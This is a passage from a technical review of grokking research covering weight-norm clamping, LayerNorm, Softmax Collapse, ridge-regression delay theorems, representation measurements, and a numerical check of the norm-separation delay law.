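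Khanh and colleagues found that rescaling the weights once and then letting training continue normally had little effect. Rescaling to between $\rho=0.70$ and 1.30 changed the median grokking time by a factor of only 1.2, whereas holding the norm between 0.90 and 1.15 changed it by a factor of 7.3. Shrinking the embeddings, the hidden layer or the output layer alone by 20% changed the grokking time by about 3%. Starting from smaller weights also made little difference, because the norm drifted back.

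They explain that the optimiser restores the norm after a single change. The simple formula for shrinking weights predicts an effect of about this size. At $\eta\lambda=0.001$, a norm 30% too high adds $\ln(1.3)/0.001\approx 260$ steps, and a norm 30% too low removes about 360. Unclamped networks took roughly 4,000 steps to grok, so the slowest should take about 1.17 times as long as the fastest. The weak effect of a single rescaling is therefore not evidence against the norm causing the delay.

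In *Omnigrok*, larger starting weights caused long delays. Those experiments mostly used weaker weight decay or lower learning rates, so the excess norm lasted much longer. This difference helps reconcile *Omnigrok*'s findings with these results.

### Is the clamp just another form of regularisation?

Holding the norm low might act like stronger weight decay, which also speeds up grokking. To check this, Khanh and colleagues trained unclamped networks with weight decays from 1 to 8 and recorded the norm and time at which each grokked. Clamped networks with $\rho$ below 1 fell on the same curve, so the researchers don't claim that a low norm has any effect beyond that of stronger regularisation.

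They do claim this for high norms. They argue that weight decay only lowers the norm, so no setting of it reaches the norms of 63 to 71 at which clamped networks grok slowly. But they also measured unclamped networks with $\lambda=0.3$ that grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as for $\rho=1.15$. The control didn't include weight decays below 1, so it couldn't have revealed this overlap.

The times may overlap as well. If the grokking time is proportional to $1/\lambda$, as in Nanda and colleagues' set-up, reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.3 would lengthen it from about 4,000 steps to about 13,600. The clamped networks at $\rho=1.15$ took 13,426. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that high norms may lie on the same curve too. If they do, the researchers' claim that weight decay cannot reach high norms would fail, but their causal result would stand. The weight-norm account would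 even gain support, because weak weight decay would then delay grokking by leaving the norm high.

The sparse parity task is to report whether an even or odd number of a few relevant bits are set, when the input also contains many irrelevant bits. On this task, clamped networks did fall on the weight-decay curve, at both low and high norms. The norm at grokking also changed with the amount of training data, unlike in modular addition.

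### Networks with LayerNorm

Many transformers contain LayerNorm, which rescales the activations inside the network to a standard size. If the weights that feed into it become ten times larger, its output is essentially unchanged. The total weight norm can therefore grow or shrink with little effect on the network's answers.

Khanh and colleagues trained one-layer attention models with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training fractions. The norm of the last weight matrix, which sits after the final LayerNorm and sets the size of the scores, varied by 3–5%. Holding that matrix, or any other single group of weights, at a high norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two.

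Without LayerNorm, the total norm had a stronger effect on grokking time than in the two-layer network. The median grokking times were 718, 6,608, 73,966 and 99,920 steps at $\rho=0.85$, 1.00, 1.15 and 1.20. An exponential with $b\approx 15$, about twice the earlier value, fitted the first three medians but overestimated the fourth.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LayerNorm, because the clamping also differed. The researchers clamped one group of weights at a time in the model with LayerNorm, but all the weights together in the model without it, so the other weights could have compensated only in the model with LayerNorm. They acknowledge that some combination of norms might still control the timing in networks with LayerNorm. Clamping the total norm in those networks would be a fairer test of whether LayerNorm removes the effect.

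All of these clamp results come from one group, which has released its code and the results for each seed.

### Effective learning rate

Several researchers have proposed other variables in place of the norm. In 2023, Zhong and two of the *Omnigrok* researchers, Liu and Tegmark, suggested a measure of network complexity. *What Can Grokking Teach Us about Learning under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) points to the effective learning rate, which compares the size of each update with the size of the weights. According to Khanh and colleagues, Lyle's team made networks learn features faster by raising this rate.

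The idea that a large weight norm delays grokking is natural, especially for networks with LayerNorm. If the overall size of the weights doesn't affect the network's answers, only the direction of the weight vector matters, and an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. A large norm would then slow every change of direction and so delay grokking.

In the two-layer network without LayerNorm, however, the effective learning rate can't account for the clamp results. Under Adam, update size is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so updates at $\rho=1.30$ and $\eta=0.008$ are about five times larger, relative to the weights, than at $\rho=0.85$ and $\eta=0.001$. If the effective learning rate set the grokking time, the network at $\rho=1.30$ should grok sooner, but it took 16,893 steps, compared with 1,492 at $\rho=0.85$. The effective learning rate probably does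 have some influence, because raising the learning rate eightfold at a fixed norm sped up grokking by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

### Numerical failure of the softmax

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, attribute the need for regularisation to the limits of computer arithmetic. The softmax function turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. After memorisation, training with cross-entropy keeps widening the gap between the scores until the computer rounds away the wrong answers' contribution to that sum. Parts of the gradient then become exactly zero and learning stops, sometimes before test accuracy has improved at all. The researchers call this Softmax Collapse.

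In 32-bit arithmetic, $1+x$ rounds to exactly 1 when $x$ is below about $6\times10^{-8}$. With one competing answer, this happens when the correct score is only about 17 ahead, since $e^{-17}\approx4\times10^{-8}$. On this account, weight decay helps by keeping the scores small enough that the gradient doesn't round to zero.

The proposed remedy is a function called StableMax, which grows linearly with positive scores instead of exponentially. For scores of 17 and 0, the softmax gives odds of 24 million to 1, while StableMax gives 18 to 1. Singh and colleagues used StableMax in their experiments and found that ordinary networks grokked after about 6,000 steps, though they would have expected on the order of 10,000.

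The same experiments suggest that rounding isn't the whole explanation. Singh and colleagues' networks without a teacher or weight decay failed to grok within 15,000 steps, even though they used StableMax. That may have been too few steps, and the training fraction of 30% was close to the point where generalisation fails altogether. Softmax Collapse also can't explain delays in networks trained on squared error, such as Kumar and colleagues' network for addition modulo 23, because squared error doesn't involve a softmax. Softmax Collapse explains why some networks stop learning without regularisation, but not why others take so long to generalise when their gradients are intact.

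### Does the norm matter through the scale of the outputs?

Khanh and colleagues propose that the weight norm controls when grokking happens in cases where it sets the size of the network's outputs. They expect this control to weaken under LayerNorm, when a penalty targets some other property of the weights, or when a task has good solutions at many different norms.

This has a plausible mechanism, though they don't derive one. With cross-entropy, larger scores leave a weaker training signal once the network has memorised its data. Suppose the correct answer is ahead by 10 points, so the remaining error is about $e^{-10}$, or 0.005%. In a network with three layers of weights, including the embeddings, raising the norm by 30% multiplies the scores by roughly $1.3^3\approx2.2$. The lead becomes 22 points and the error falls by a factor of about 160,000. Under plain gradient descent, the network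 would then change extremely slowly. Adam's rescaling of the gradients offsets much of this, which may be why the measured delay grew only about sevenfold.

This mechanism would link the norm to two other findings. Very large scores lead to Softmax Collapse, which could be the extreme case of the same weakening signal. Kumar and colleagues removed grokking from MNIST networks and a transformer by lowering the output multiplier $c$ without reducing the starting norm, as one would expect if the output scale is what matters and the norm is only one way to change it.

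The proposal is consistent with many of the counterexamples, partly because it claims less than *Omnigrok* did. Networks that grok with a rising norm refute the claim that the norm must fall, but so does the clamp study itself. None of the experiments with rising norms held the norm at several values and measured the delay, so they don't test how the norm affects timing. Minegishi and colleagues' tickets are also compatible with the proposal, which allows for other influences. It predicts how the grokking time changes with the norm in a given network, but doesn't explain why that time is about 4,000 steps at $\rho=1$. The network's structure could help determine that number, as could the amount of training data, which changes the grokking time but hardly changes the norm at which networks grok.

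Notsawo and colleagues' ReLU network is harder to explain by output scale. It learned modular addition without LayerNorm, so its norm should set the scale of its outputs and a rising norm should slow it down, but it still generalised. Khanh and colleagues exempt this case because the penalty acted on something other than the Euclidean norm, but that extra condition doesn't follow from the idea about scale. The ℓ1 penalty may have sped up generalisation by more than the rising norm slowed it, and clamping the Euclidean norm in that network could show whether it did. Kumar and colleagues' network raises the same problem without any penalty. It used squared error, for which larger outputs don't weaken the training signal in the same way, so any effect of scale would have to come from the kernel regime instead. Khanh and colleagues clamped only networks trained on modular addition and sparse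 parity, so the clamp remains untested on the image and text tasks Golechha studied.

The same group has published evidence that the norm is not the immediate trigger. In a comparison matched for norm, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) identifies a drop in the entropy of the network's representation, rather than a change in the norm, as the signal just before generalisation. Both findings can be true if a high norm delays grokking by slowing the change in the representation. Khanh and colleagues saw Fourier features form while the norm was falling, but they didn't manipulate the features, so their experiments can't show that the norm acts through those features.

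One could test the role of output scale more directly by holding the norm at $\rho=1.30$ and lowering the output multiplier until the scores shrink to their size at $\rho=1$. If output scale causes the delay, the network should grok after about 4,000 steps instead of 28,000. If it still takes 28,000, the norm must delay grokking in some other way.

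## Must the representation change for generalisation to be delayed?

Several models whose features never change still generalise late, so a delay doesn't require the representation to change. It is harder to tell whether neural networks generalise late for the same reason as these simpler models.

### Linear models with enough data

In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, so the features are simply the inputs. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear student to imitate a linear teacher on $n$ random inputs with $d$ coordinates each. Let $D$ be the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's. With one output, squared error and no weight decay, gradient flow gives

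$$\frac{dD}{dt}=-2\eta\,G D,\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

If $D$ is the error in the weights, the training loss is $D^{\mathsf T}GD$ and the test loss is $|D|^2$. The matrix $G$ measures how much the training inputs vary in each direction. In directions where they vary little, an error barely raises the training loss, so training reduces it slowly, but it still contributes fully to the test loss. The test loss therefore falls later than the training loss.

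When there are more examples than coordinates, the lag has a simple formula. Let $q=d/n$. The smallest eigenvalue of $G$ is about $(1-\sqrt q)^2$, and it sets the rate at which both losses fall late in training. By then the test loss is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\sqrt q)^2$, so it reaches a given strict threshold later by

$$\Delta t\approx\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt q}}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt q)^2}.$$

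At a learning rate of 0.01, this is about 40 steps for $q=0.1$ and 56,000 for $q=0.9$. Looser thresholds give shorter delays.

Levi and colleagues measure accuracy as *Omnigrok* does in its student–teacher task, counting an answer as correct when its error is below a threshold. The loss does not change abruptly at that threshold, and they call the late jump in accuracy "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". Larger starting weights also lengthen the delay in their model, but only because they multiply the training and test losses by the same factor. This has the same effect as making the threshold stricter.

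*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also describe models that generalise late without weight decay. In the second, regularisation determines whether a model can reach a given test score.

### Ridge regression with too few examples

When there are fewer examples than coordinates, fitting the training data leaves some of the linear student's errors uncorrected, so the student never generalises fully. Weight decay can remove most of the remaining error, over a time proportional to $1/\lambda$. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved a theorem about this case for ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty.

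Their model computes $\theta\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed list of $m$ features and $m$ is larger than the number of examples $n$. The true rule has the same form, with weights $\theta^*$. Each step of gradient descent is

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[(\theta_t-\theta^*)\cdot\phi(x_i)\bigr]\,\phi(x_i).$$

The sum on the right is a combination of the $n$ training feature vectors. At least $m-n$ directions are perpendicular to all of them, and the sum has no component there. One can therefore split the weights into a fitted part, which lies in the span of the training features, and a free part $\theta_\perp$, which is perpendicular to it. Only weight decay acts on the free part:

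$$\theta_\perp(t)=(1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_\perp(0).$$

The fitted part moves much faster. If $s$ is an eigenvalue of $G$, now computed from the features, the distance from the final value along the corresponding direction shrinks like $(1-\eta s-\eta\lambda)^t$. When $\lambda$ is much smaller than $s$, the model fits its training data long before the free part changes noticeably. The free part doesn't affect training predictions, but it still holds its random starting values, which add random errors to predictions on new inputs. These errors fade over a time proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

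The default settings in Xu and colleagues' experiments make a convenient example: $n=100$, $m=1000$, $\eta=1$, $\lambda=10^{-4}$, starting weights with variance 1, features drawn from a normal distribution with variance $1/m$, and a true rule of norm 1. The expected mean squared errors are then roughly:

| Step | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 0.006 | 0.85 |
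| 3,000 | below 0.00001 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | below 0.00001 | 0.12 |
| 23,000 | below 0.00001 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the model fits its data within 300 steps and generalises after about 23,000. Dividing $\lambda$ by ten would delay generalisation to about 230,000 steps and leave the fitting time almost unchanged. Without weight decay, the test error would stay near 0.9 indefinitely.

The theorem bounds both times. Let $\varepsilon$ and $c$ be the thresholds for training and test error, $\nu^2$ the variance of the starting weights, $b$ the largest possible length of a feature vector, $s_{\min}$ the smallest positive eigenvalue of $G$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ the smallest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix for all inputs. Then, with high probability,

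$$t_{\text{train}}\le\frac{1}{2\eta\,s_{\min}}\ln\frac{6b^2\|\theta_0\|^2}{\varepsilon},\qquad
t_{\text{test}}\ge\frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{(m-n)\,\nu^2/2}{\bigl(\sqrt{c/\sigma_{\min}}+\|\theta^*\|\bigr)^2},$$

and the test error eventually falls below $\varepsilon$ and stays there. Only the second bound contains $\lambda$, so a small enough $\lambda$ makes the delay as long as one likes.

The proof requires:

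- a learning rate below $1/(\lambda+b^2)$;
- a weight decay that is small relative to $\varepsilon/\|\theta^*\|^2$ and $b\sqrt\varepsilon/\|\theta^*\|$;
- enough features beyond $n$ for the random free part to outweigh the true rule;
- a number of examples at least proportional to $b^4\|\theta^*\|^4/\varepsilon^2$.

For the example above, a version of the bounds for normally distributed features guarantees that the model fits the training data by about step 1,500 and that its test error stays above 0.01 until about step 12,000.

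Xu and colleagues describe this as the first proof to cover all three stages: an early fit, a long period of poor generalisation, and good generalisation at the end. It is a real advance on theorems that stop at the change of regime. But the example shows how little a model may have to learn in order to grok. The correct outputs there have a mean square of only 0.001, so a model with all its weights at zero would pass the test threshold immediately. The trained model spends the delay losing its random starting weights rather than discovering the rule. Their experiment with a fully trained two-layer ReLU network has the same limitation, because the correct answer is always zero. (The theorem itself isn't confined to such cases. With enough examples, $\varepsilon$ can be far below the error of always answering zero.)

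### Gaussian processes

Miller and colleagues had already observed grokking in linear regression, though only in a contrived setting. They trained the model on two points, added three useless inputs to the one useful input, and started the weights at 0.9 on the useless inputs and 0.0005 on the useful one. Validation accuracy was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000, and caught up by about epoch 2,000.

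They also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples through a kernel. One task was to find the parity of three bits in an input that also contained 37 irrelevant numbers. This is weaker evidence about fixed features than a fully fixed kernel would give, because training kept the kernel's form but adjusted its amplitude and its lengthscale, which sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar.

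Neither kind of model grokked when Miller and colleagues removed the complexity penalty. They suggest a general mechanism in which, if training first reaches a complex solution with low error, the penalty then slowly moves the model towards a simpler one. They don't claim that this mechanism explains every case of grokking, and it doesn't explain Levi and colleagues' student model, which groks without a penalty.

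### Why the timing does not settle the matter

Kim further divides the free part of a linear model into directions that change predictions on new inputs and directions that change no predictions. In his synthetic model, which has 60 weights and eight training examples, eight directions affect the training predictions, 12 affect only predictions on other inputs, and 40 affect no predictions. Weight decay shrinks the last two groups at the same rate, but only the group of 12 contributes to the late fall in test error. The total weight norm includes all three groups, which may be one reason it is a poor indicator of when a network generalises.

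He then tested the timing formula on a real grokking task, addition modulo 17. He trained a two-layer network on 158 of the 289 pairs, starting from weights five times the standard size. In one run, it fitted the training pairs by about step 400 and passed 90% test accuracy around step 10,500. Across 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum, the grokking time of the runs that generalised was proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$, with a fitted exponent of 1.01 against a predicted 1. The rate at which test loss fell late in training was also within 25% of the prediction.

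The network's features changed, even though the fixed-feature theory succeeded by these measures. At step 2,000, Kim recorded the free directions that affected predictions on new inputs. If the features had stayed the same, the weights along those directions should have shrunk at the predicted rate. They shrank several times more slowly, which means the directions had rotated as the network learned new features.

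A delay proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$ appears both in ridge regression, where features can't change, and in a network whose features have been shown to change. This scaling is evidence that weight decay drives the late stage, but it can't show what weight decay does there. All of Kim's modular-addition runs used one architecture and one random seed, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

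### Evidence that networks need new features

There is a strong argument that fixed features are not enough for generalisation on modular addition. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that the initial kernel can't generalise from a small share of the table, so shrinking the free part of the weights would only lead to a solution that fails on new sums. Interventions also support this. Freezing the embeddings suppressed grokking in one network, and guiding the kernel towards a trained network's kernel made generalisation happen earlier.

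Chou and colleagues looked at when the features improve. They trained feed-forward networks and transformers on addition modulo 113, permutations of five objects, and the parity of three bits hidden among 40. They split each network into an encoder, which is everything up to the last hidden layer, and a readout, which is the final layer that turns the encoder's features into scores.

Their main measure of the features is the critical dimension. To compute it, they group the encoder's outputs by correct answer, project them onto a few random directions, and check whether a flat boundary can still separate the groups. The critical dimension is the smallest number of directions for which the groups can be separated at least half the time. A low value means the groups are well separated.

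The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. By the time test accuracy began to rise, the dimension had completed 20% to 80% of its fall on training examples and 5% to 50% of its fall on test examples. Chou and colleagues take this as evidence against a strict lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay fixed until generalisation begins. Kumar and colleagues' theory is less strict and allows features to start changing before test accuracy does. In some networks, nearly all of the fall on test examples came after test accuracy began to rise.

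In the meantime the readout favoured the training examples. Chou and colleagues measured this by comparing how well the last layer's kernel matched the correct answers on training and test examples. In the permutation network they show in detail, the gap between the two peaked at about the point where the network had fitted its training data, then closed as the network grokked. The gap was much smaller in control runs without a delay. They conclude that the encoder improves slowly while the readout quickly adapts to the training set. The measurements fit this account well, but they are observational, cover only the last layer, and don't establish that the readout causes the delay.

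Studies of the whole kernel have also found changes during the plateau. According to Pracher and colleagues' review, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2024) report that the kernel's leading patterns become more relevant to the task as the network generalises, and Lin (2025) reports that they align with the Fourier waves of the final solution. But Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that the kernel can change substantially before the changes in representation that track generalisation more closely. A change in the kernel therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is learning the features it needs.

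### When to measure the representation

The apparent relation between representation and generalisation also depends on when one measures it. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embeddings, essentially the same count of directions that Liu and colleagues used for their transformer. The experiments held the norm of two-layer networks at several values and continued for 200,000 steps, long after the networks had grokked.

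In the networks that grokked fastest on addition modulo 59, the effective rank fell from about 50 at grokking to about 7 by the end of training. Across the norms at which networks generalised fully, the effective rank at grokking was typically three to five times the final one. Networks with similar effective ranks at grokking could also end with very different ones. In networks held at 1.05 times the reference norm, the effective rank fell from 48 to 12. In those held at 1.00 times the reference norm, it fell only from 46 to 42, and these networks never reached perfect test accuracy.

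Compression came a median of 18,000 steps after grokking, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. The lag depends on the architecture. In a transformer without LayerNorm, 87% of the fall in rank came before grokking, compared with 25% in the same transformer with LayerNorm, though this comparison used few seeds. The final rank also needs checking, because some networks settled at one rank and then fell to a lower one much later. The audit is a single-author preprint from the group behind the norm-clamp experiments, so independent replication would be useful here too.

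The representation seems to change in several ways at different times, so these results don't mean that networks generalise first and change their representation afterwards. Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of synchronised Fourier structure reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking on average. By contrast, *Topological Signatures of Grokking* found that the loop in the embeddings became pronounced about 1,000 steps after test accuracy rose. The networks and definitions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The early growth of Fourier structure could have caused generalisation, but a change that comes 18,000 steps after generalisation can't have.

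### One phenomenon or several?

One could read all these cases as a single phenomenon with several causes. In each, training quickly corrects the errors that matter most for the training loss, while errors that matter for new examples shrink more slowly. The cases where weight decay drives the slow part are more closely connected, because Boursier and colleagues' account of slow drift along a surface of perfect fits describes both ridge regression and neural networks. For a linear model this surface is flat and the features are the same everywhere on it, but for a network it can curve, so the same drift towards smaller weights can also build new features.

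On the other reading, these are different phenomena that produce similar accuracy curves. Levi and colleagues' student improves steadily and appears to jump only because of the accuracy threshold. The ridge model in the example discards random noise. The MNIST network that Chou and colleagues examined recovers from damage that its unusual training caused. A network that groks modular addition at first guesses the sums it wasn't trained on and later computes them, which its initial features can't support. Chou and colleagues also found that, even on the same task, feed-forward networks and transformers separated their groups through opposite changes in geometry.

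The first reading seems right about the timing and the second about what the models learn. Kim's experiment shows that results on how the delay scales with weight decay can carry over from ridge regression to networks. Claims that grokking is merely an artefact of accuracy or the loss of initial noise don't carry over to modular addition, where test loss and accuracy both stay poor for thousands of steps and then improve sharply.

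Interventions during the plateau could separate the cases more cleanly than further measurements of the delay:

| Intervention after memorisation | If features are fixed | If generalisation needs new features |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the network with its linear approximation at the current weights and continue training | it generalises at about the same time | it generalises much later or not at all |
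| Fit a new readout to the training examples at intervals | its test accuracy stays the same | its test accuracy rises as the features improve |
| Multiply the free part of the weights by 10 | the delay grows by a predictable number of steps | the prediction fails as the free directions rotate |

The first of these is the most direct, because it removes feature learning but keeps weight decay. It also goes beyond Mohamadi and colleagues' theorem, which covers the initial kernel but not the one a network has after memorising its data. Kim has carried out the third in his linear model, with the momentum rescaled to match, but not yet in a neural network. The training predictions didn't change, and the delay grew by about 480 steps for each factor of $e$, or 1,100 for a factor of 10, as he had calculated.

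Switching off weight decay during the plateau would test whether further improvement depends on weight decay. Ridge regression would stop improving at once, whereas Levi and colleagues' student and Kumar and colleagues' networks generalise without any weight decay. But this test can't detect feature learning, because in Pracher and colleagues' theory the growth of new features also depends on the error that weight decay leaves behind.

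## How well do the theories predict when grokking begins?

A theory of the delay can predict whether a network will grok, how the delay changes with the training settings, or the step at which a given network starts to generalise. A theory that predicts one of these correctly may not predict the others. If the delay is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, doubling the weight decay halves it, but the proportionality alone doesn't determine whether the delay is a thousand steps or a million.

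To predict when grokking begins, a formula must also use only inputs that are available beforehand. Researchers choose the learning rate, weight decay and training examples before training, and they can measure the weight norm at memorisation as soon as the network reaches that point. They can't measure the norm after grokking until the delay is over, so a formula that needs it can explain the delay but not predict it.

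The table compares the main predictions. In the last row, $V_{\text{mem}}$ and $V_{\text{post}}$ are the squared weight norms at memorisation and after grokking.

| Theory | Predicted quantity | Formula | Tested on | Agreement | Fitted or measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective theory | steps until the embeddings are ordered | $\propto 1/(\kappa_3\eta)$ | addition with $p=10$, several training fractions | same trend, different values | nothing |
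| *Omnigrok* | delay | $\ln(w_0/w_c)/(\eta\lambda)$ | student–teacher task, MNIST | proportional to $1/\lambda$, except under weak decay on MNIST | $w_c$, from separate runs at fixed norms |
| Lyu and colleagues | end of the kernel regime | $\ln\alpha/(\eta\lambda)$ | multiplication table with missing entries | within a factor of about four | nothing |
| Xu and colleagues | bounds on fitting and generalisation times | lower bound on generalisation $\propto 1/(\eta\lambda)$ | ridge regression | bound is about half the actual time in the worked example | nothing |
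| Kim | scaling of the grokking time | $\propto(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$ | 27 settings, addition modulo 17 | exponent 1.01, against a predicted 1 | the constant |
| Pracher and colleagues | scaling of the grokking time, boundaries between outcomes | $\propto 1/(\eta\lambda)$ | 7,560 MLPs and 1,890 transformers, addition modulo 23 | scaling holds on both grids | the constant and the boundary curves |
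| *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* | delay | $\propto\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})/(\eta\lambda)$ | 293 runs on three tasks | within about 20% for four weight decays, with the constant set to ½ | $V_{\text{post}}$ |

Most of the agreement in the table is on the factor $1/(\eta\lambda)$, which appears both in models with fixed features and in models with changing features. The effective theory is the best of these at predicting whether a small network can generalise, because it derives the critical training fraction from the training examples alone.

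The theories also don't all predict the same event. Pracher and colleagues recorded when their MLPs reached 10% test accuracy, but they used 80% for their transformers because transformers that crossed 10% early often fell back below it.

### The norm-separation law

The most explicit attempt to predict the length of the delay is the norm-separation law, which Khanh and three colleagues published in March 2026, three months before their group's clamp experiments. It states that

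$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the squared norm $V=\|\theta\|^2$ shrinks. They take $\gamma=\eta\lambda$ for gradient descent and at least that for AdamW. As in *Omnigrok*, the delay is the time that weight decay takes to shrink the weights.

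The full law has a second term, $\ln(p/\delta)/\Delta$, for the time a statistical test with error rate $\delta$ needs to confirm the change. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest excess in validation loss before the change. The researchers neglect this term in practice, which seems right because the test doesn't affect when the network generalises.

The proof assumes that the network can fit its training data in many ways, and that memorised solutions have a larger norm than the Fourier solution. It also requires a smooth loss, a learning rate that is small relative to the weight decay, and a training gradient of zero wherever the fit is perfect. The optimiser must also reach a large-norm memorised solution before weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights.

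The most doubtful assumption is that the outputs are approximately linear in the weights throughout the delay. This implies that the features stay fixed while the network is developing its Fourier features. The paper's sufficient condition requires a width far above 2,000, but the transformers had a width of 128. Khanh and colleagues respond that an exponential curve fits the norm with $R^2$ above 0.99. But weight decay shrinks the norm exponentially whenever the training gradient is weak, even if the features are changing, so the fit doesn't test linearity.

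Of the 293 runs, 258 were on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. The standard set-up was a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW on half of the addition table modulo 97, with $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$. Both times use a threshold of 99% accuracy. Khanh and colleagues report that grokking time is inversely proportional to weight decay ($R^2=0.97$) and to learning rate ($R^2=0.92$). Across seven moduli, the predicted and observed delays correlated at 0.91.

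### Checking the law against its own data

The law doesn't specify the constant, but it can be derived. Each step of pure weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, and so their squared norm by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2\approx1-2\eta\lambda$. An appendix to the paper uses the same rate. The predicted delay is then $\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})/(2\eta\lambda)$, which is *Omnigrok*'s estimate with measured norms in place of $w_0$ and $w_c$.

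At $\lambda=0.1$, the average squared norm fell from 13,419 at memorisation to 1,942 after grokking. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.94, so

$$\frac{1.94}{2\times0.001\times0.1}=9{,}700\ \text{steps}.$$

For this experiment, the paper gives the delay multiplied by $\lambda$ and divided by the logarithm, which is 625, rather than the delay itself. The observed delay is therefore about $625\times1.94/0.1\approx12{,}100$ steps. At $\lambda=1$, the logarithm is 2.28, so the predicted delay is $2.28/0.002=1{,}140$ steps, and the observed delay is $434\times2.28\approx990$ steps. The same calculation works for the other two weight decays at which every network grokked.

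| $\lambda$ | $\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})$ | Predicted delay | Observed delay | Observed delay × $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 9,700 | 12,100 | 1,210 |
| 0.3 | 2.37 | 3,950 | 4,190 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2,400 | 2,150 | 1,070 |
| 1 | 2.28 | 1,140 | 990 | 990 |

The predictions are within about 20% without any fitted constant, which is good for such a simple formula. But the last column shows that most of this accuracy comes from the $1/\lambda$ factor. The rule "delay = 1,130/$\lambda$", which has one fitted constant and does not use the norms, comes within about 14% of every row. Dividing the four values by the logarithm of the norm ratio makes them less constant.

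The experiment on different moduli is a better test of the logarithm because it held the learning rate and weight decay fixed. From $p=53$ to $p=127$, the predicted delay fell from 1,679 to 1,004 steps, a factor of 1.7, while the observed delay fell from 2,086 to 585, a factor of 3.6. The prediction has the right direction but understates the fall. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.91, which only requires the predicted and observed delays to move together. More than half of the observed fall occurred because memorisation came later, at step 1,086 instead of step 250.

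Multiplication shows the same weakness. For $p=97$, the delay was about 3.5 times as long as for addition (3,320 steps against 950). Khanh and colleagues attribute this to the larger norm at memorisation, but the logarithm of the norm ratio was only 1.2 times as large as for addition.

The fit to the learning rate is the weakest of those reported. Lowering $\eta$ from 0.002 to 0.0001, a factor of 20, raised the average grokking time from 840 to about 100,000 steps, a factor of 119. The linear fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.92, gives a grokking time of about −5,400 steps at $\eta=0.002$ and −70 at the standard learning rate. A few very long runs dominate this kind of fit. In a separate grid that varied both $\eta$ and $\lambda$, the researchers report a coefficient of variation of about 2.7, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the product $\eta\lambda$ governs the timing there.

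### A forecast made at memorisation

Because $V_{\text{post}}$ is unknown until a network has grokked, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* also proposes a way to estimate it early. When training accuracy reaches 99%, one records $V_{\text{mem}}$ and follows the squared norm for another 100 steps. One then fits the curve

$$V_t=A\rho^t+C,$$

takes $1-\rho$ as the shrinking rate and the floor $C$ as $V_{\text{post}}$, and puts both into the law. The reported mean error is 34.6% over 60 random seeds, with 57 of the 60 forecasts too long. The researchers recommend training for 1.5 times the predicted delay before giving up.

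The procedure has a mathematical flaw. The law's formula describes a norm that passes $V_{\text{post}}$ as it decays towards zero, but a curve that levels off at $C$ never reaches $C$.

The curve is also hard to fit from only 100 steps, because at a typical rate of 0.0014 per step the norm completes only about 13% of its fall in that time. Suppose that $V$ starts at 3,900. A curve with a floor of 600 and a rate of 0.0014 differs by only 0.1% after 100 steps from one with a floor of 100 and a rate of 0.00122, but the first gives a forecast of about 1,340 steps and the second about 3,010.

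The published error probably doesn't come from this procedure. For the first ten seeds, Khanh and colleagues list a predicted delay for each run, based on a curve they fitted from memorisation to grokking. These predictions have a mean error of 31%, the midpoint of the interval they give for the ten-seed forecast (17.6–44.5%). The predictions also seem to use the rate $2\eta\lambda$ rather than the fitted one. This is easiest to check in the experiment on different moduli, where the paper lists both norms. For $p=97$, $\ln(4297/307)/0.002$ is 1,320 steps and the listed prediction is 1,322, but the fitted rate would give about 1,820. So the 34.6% seems to measure how well the formula works on runs that have already grokked.

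Even in hindsight, the law is less accurate than guessing each network's delay from the average of the other nine, which gives a mean error of 13%. The ten delays ranged from 800 to 1,400 steps. The listed predictions have a correlation of about 0.02 with the observed delays, so the law couldn't be used to tell which of these networks would grok late. Khanh and colleagues single out a network that memorised late, with a smaller norm, and for which the law predicted a shorter delay of 988 steps. Its delay was 1,000 steps, but four other networks had the same delay, and the law predicted 1,251 to 1,332 steps for them.

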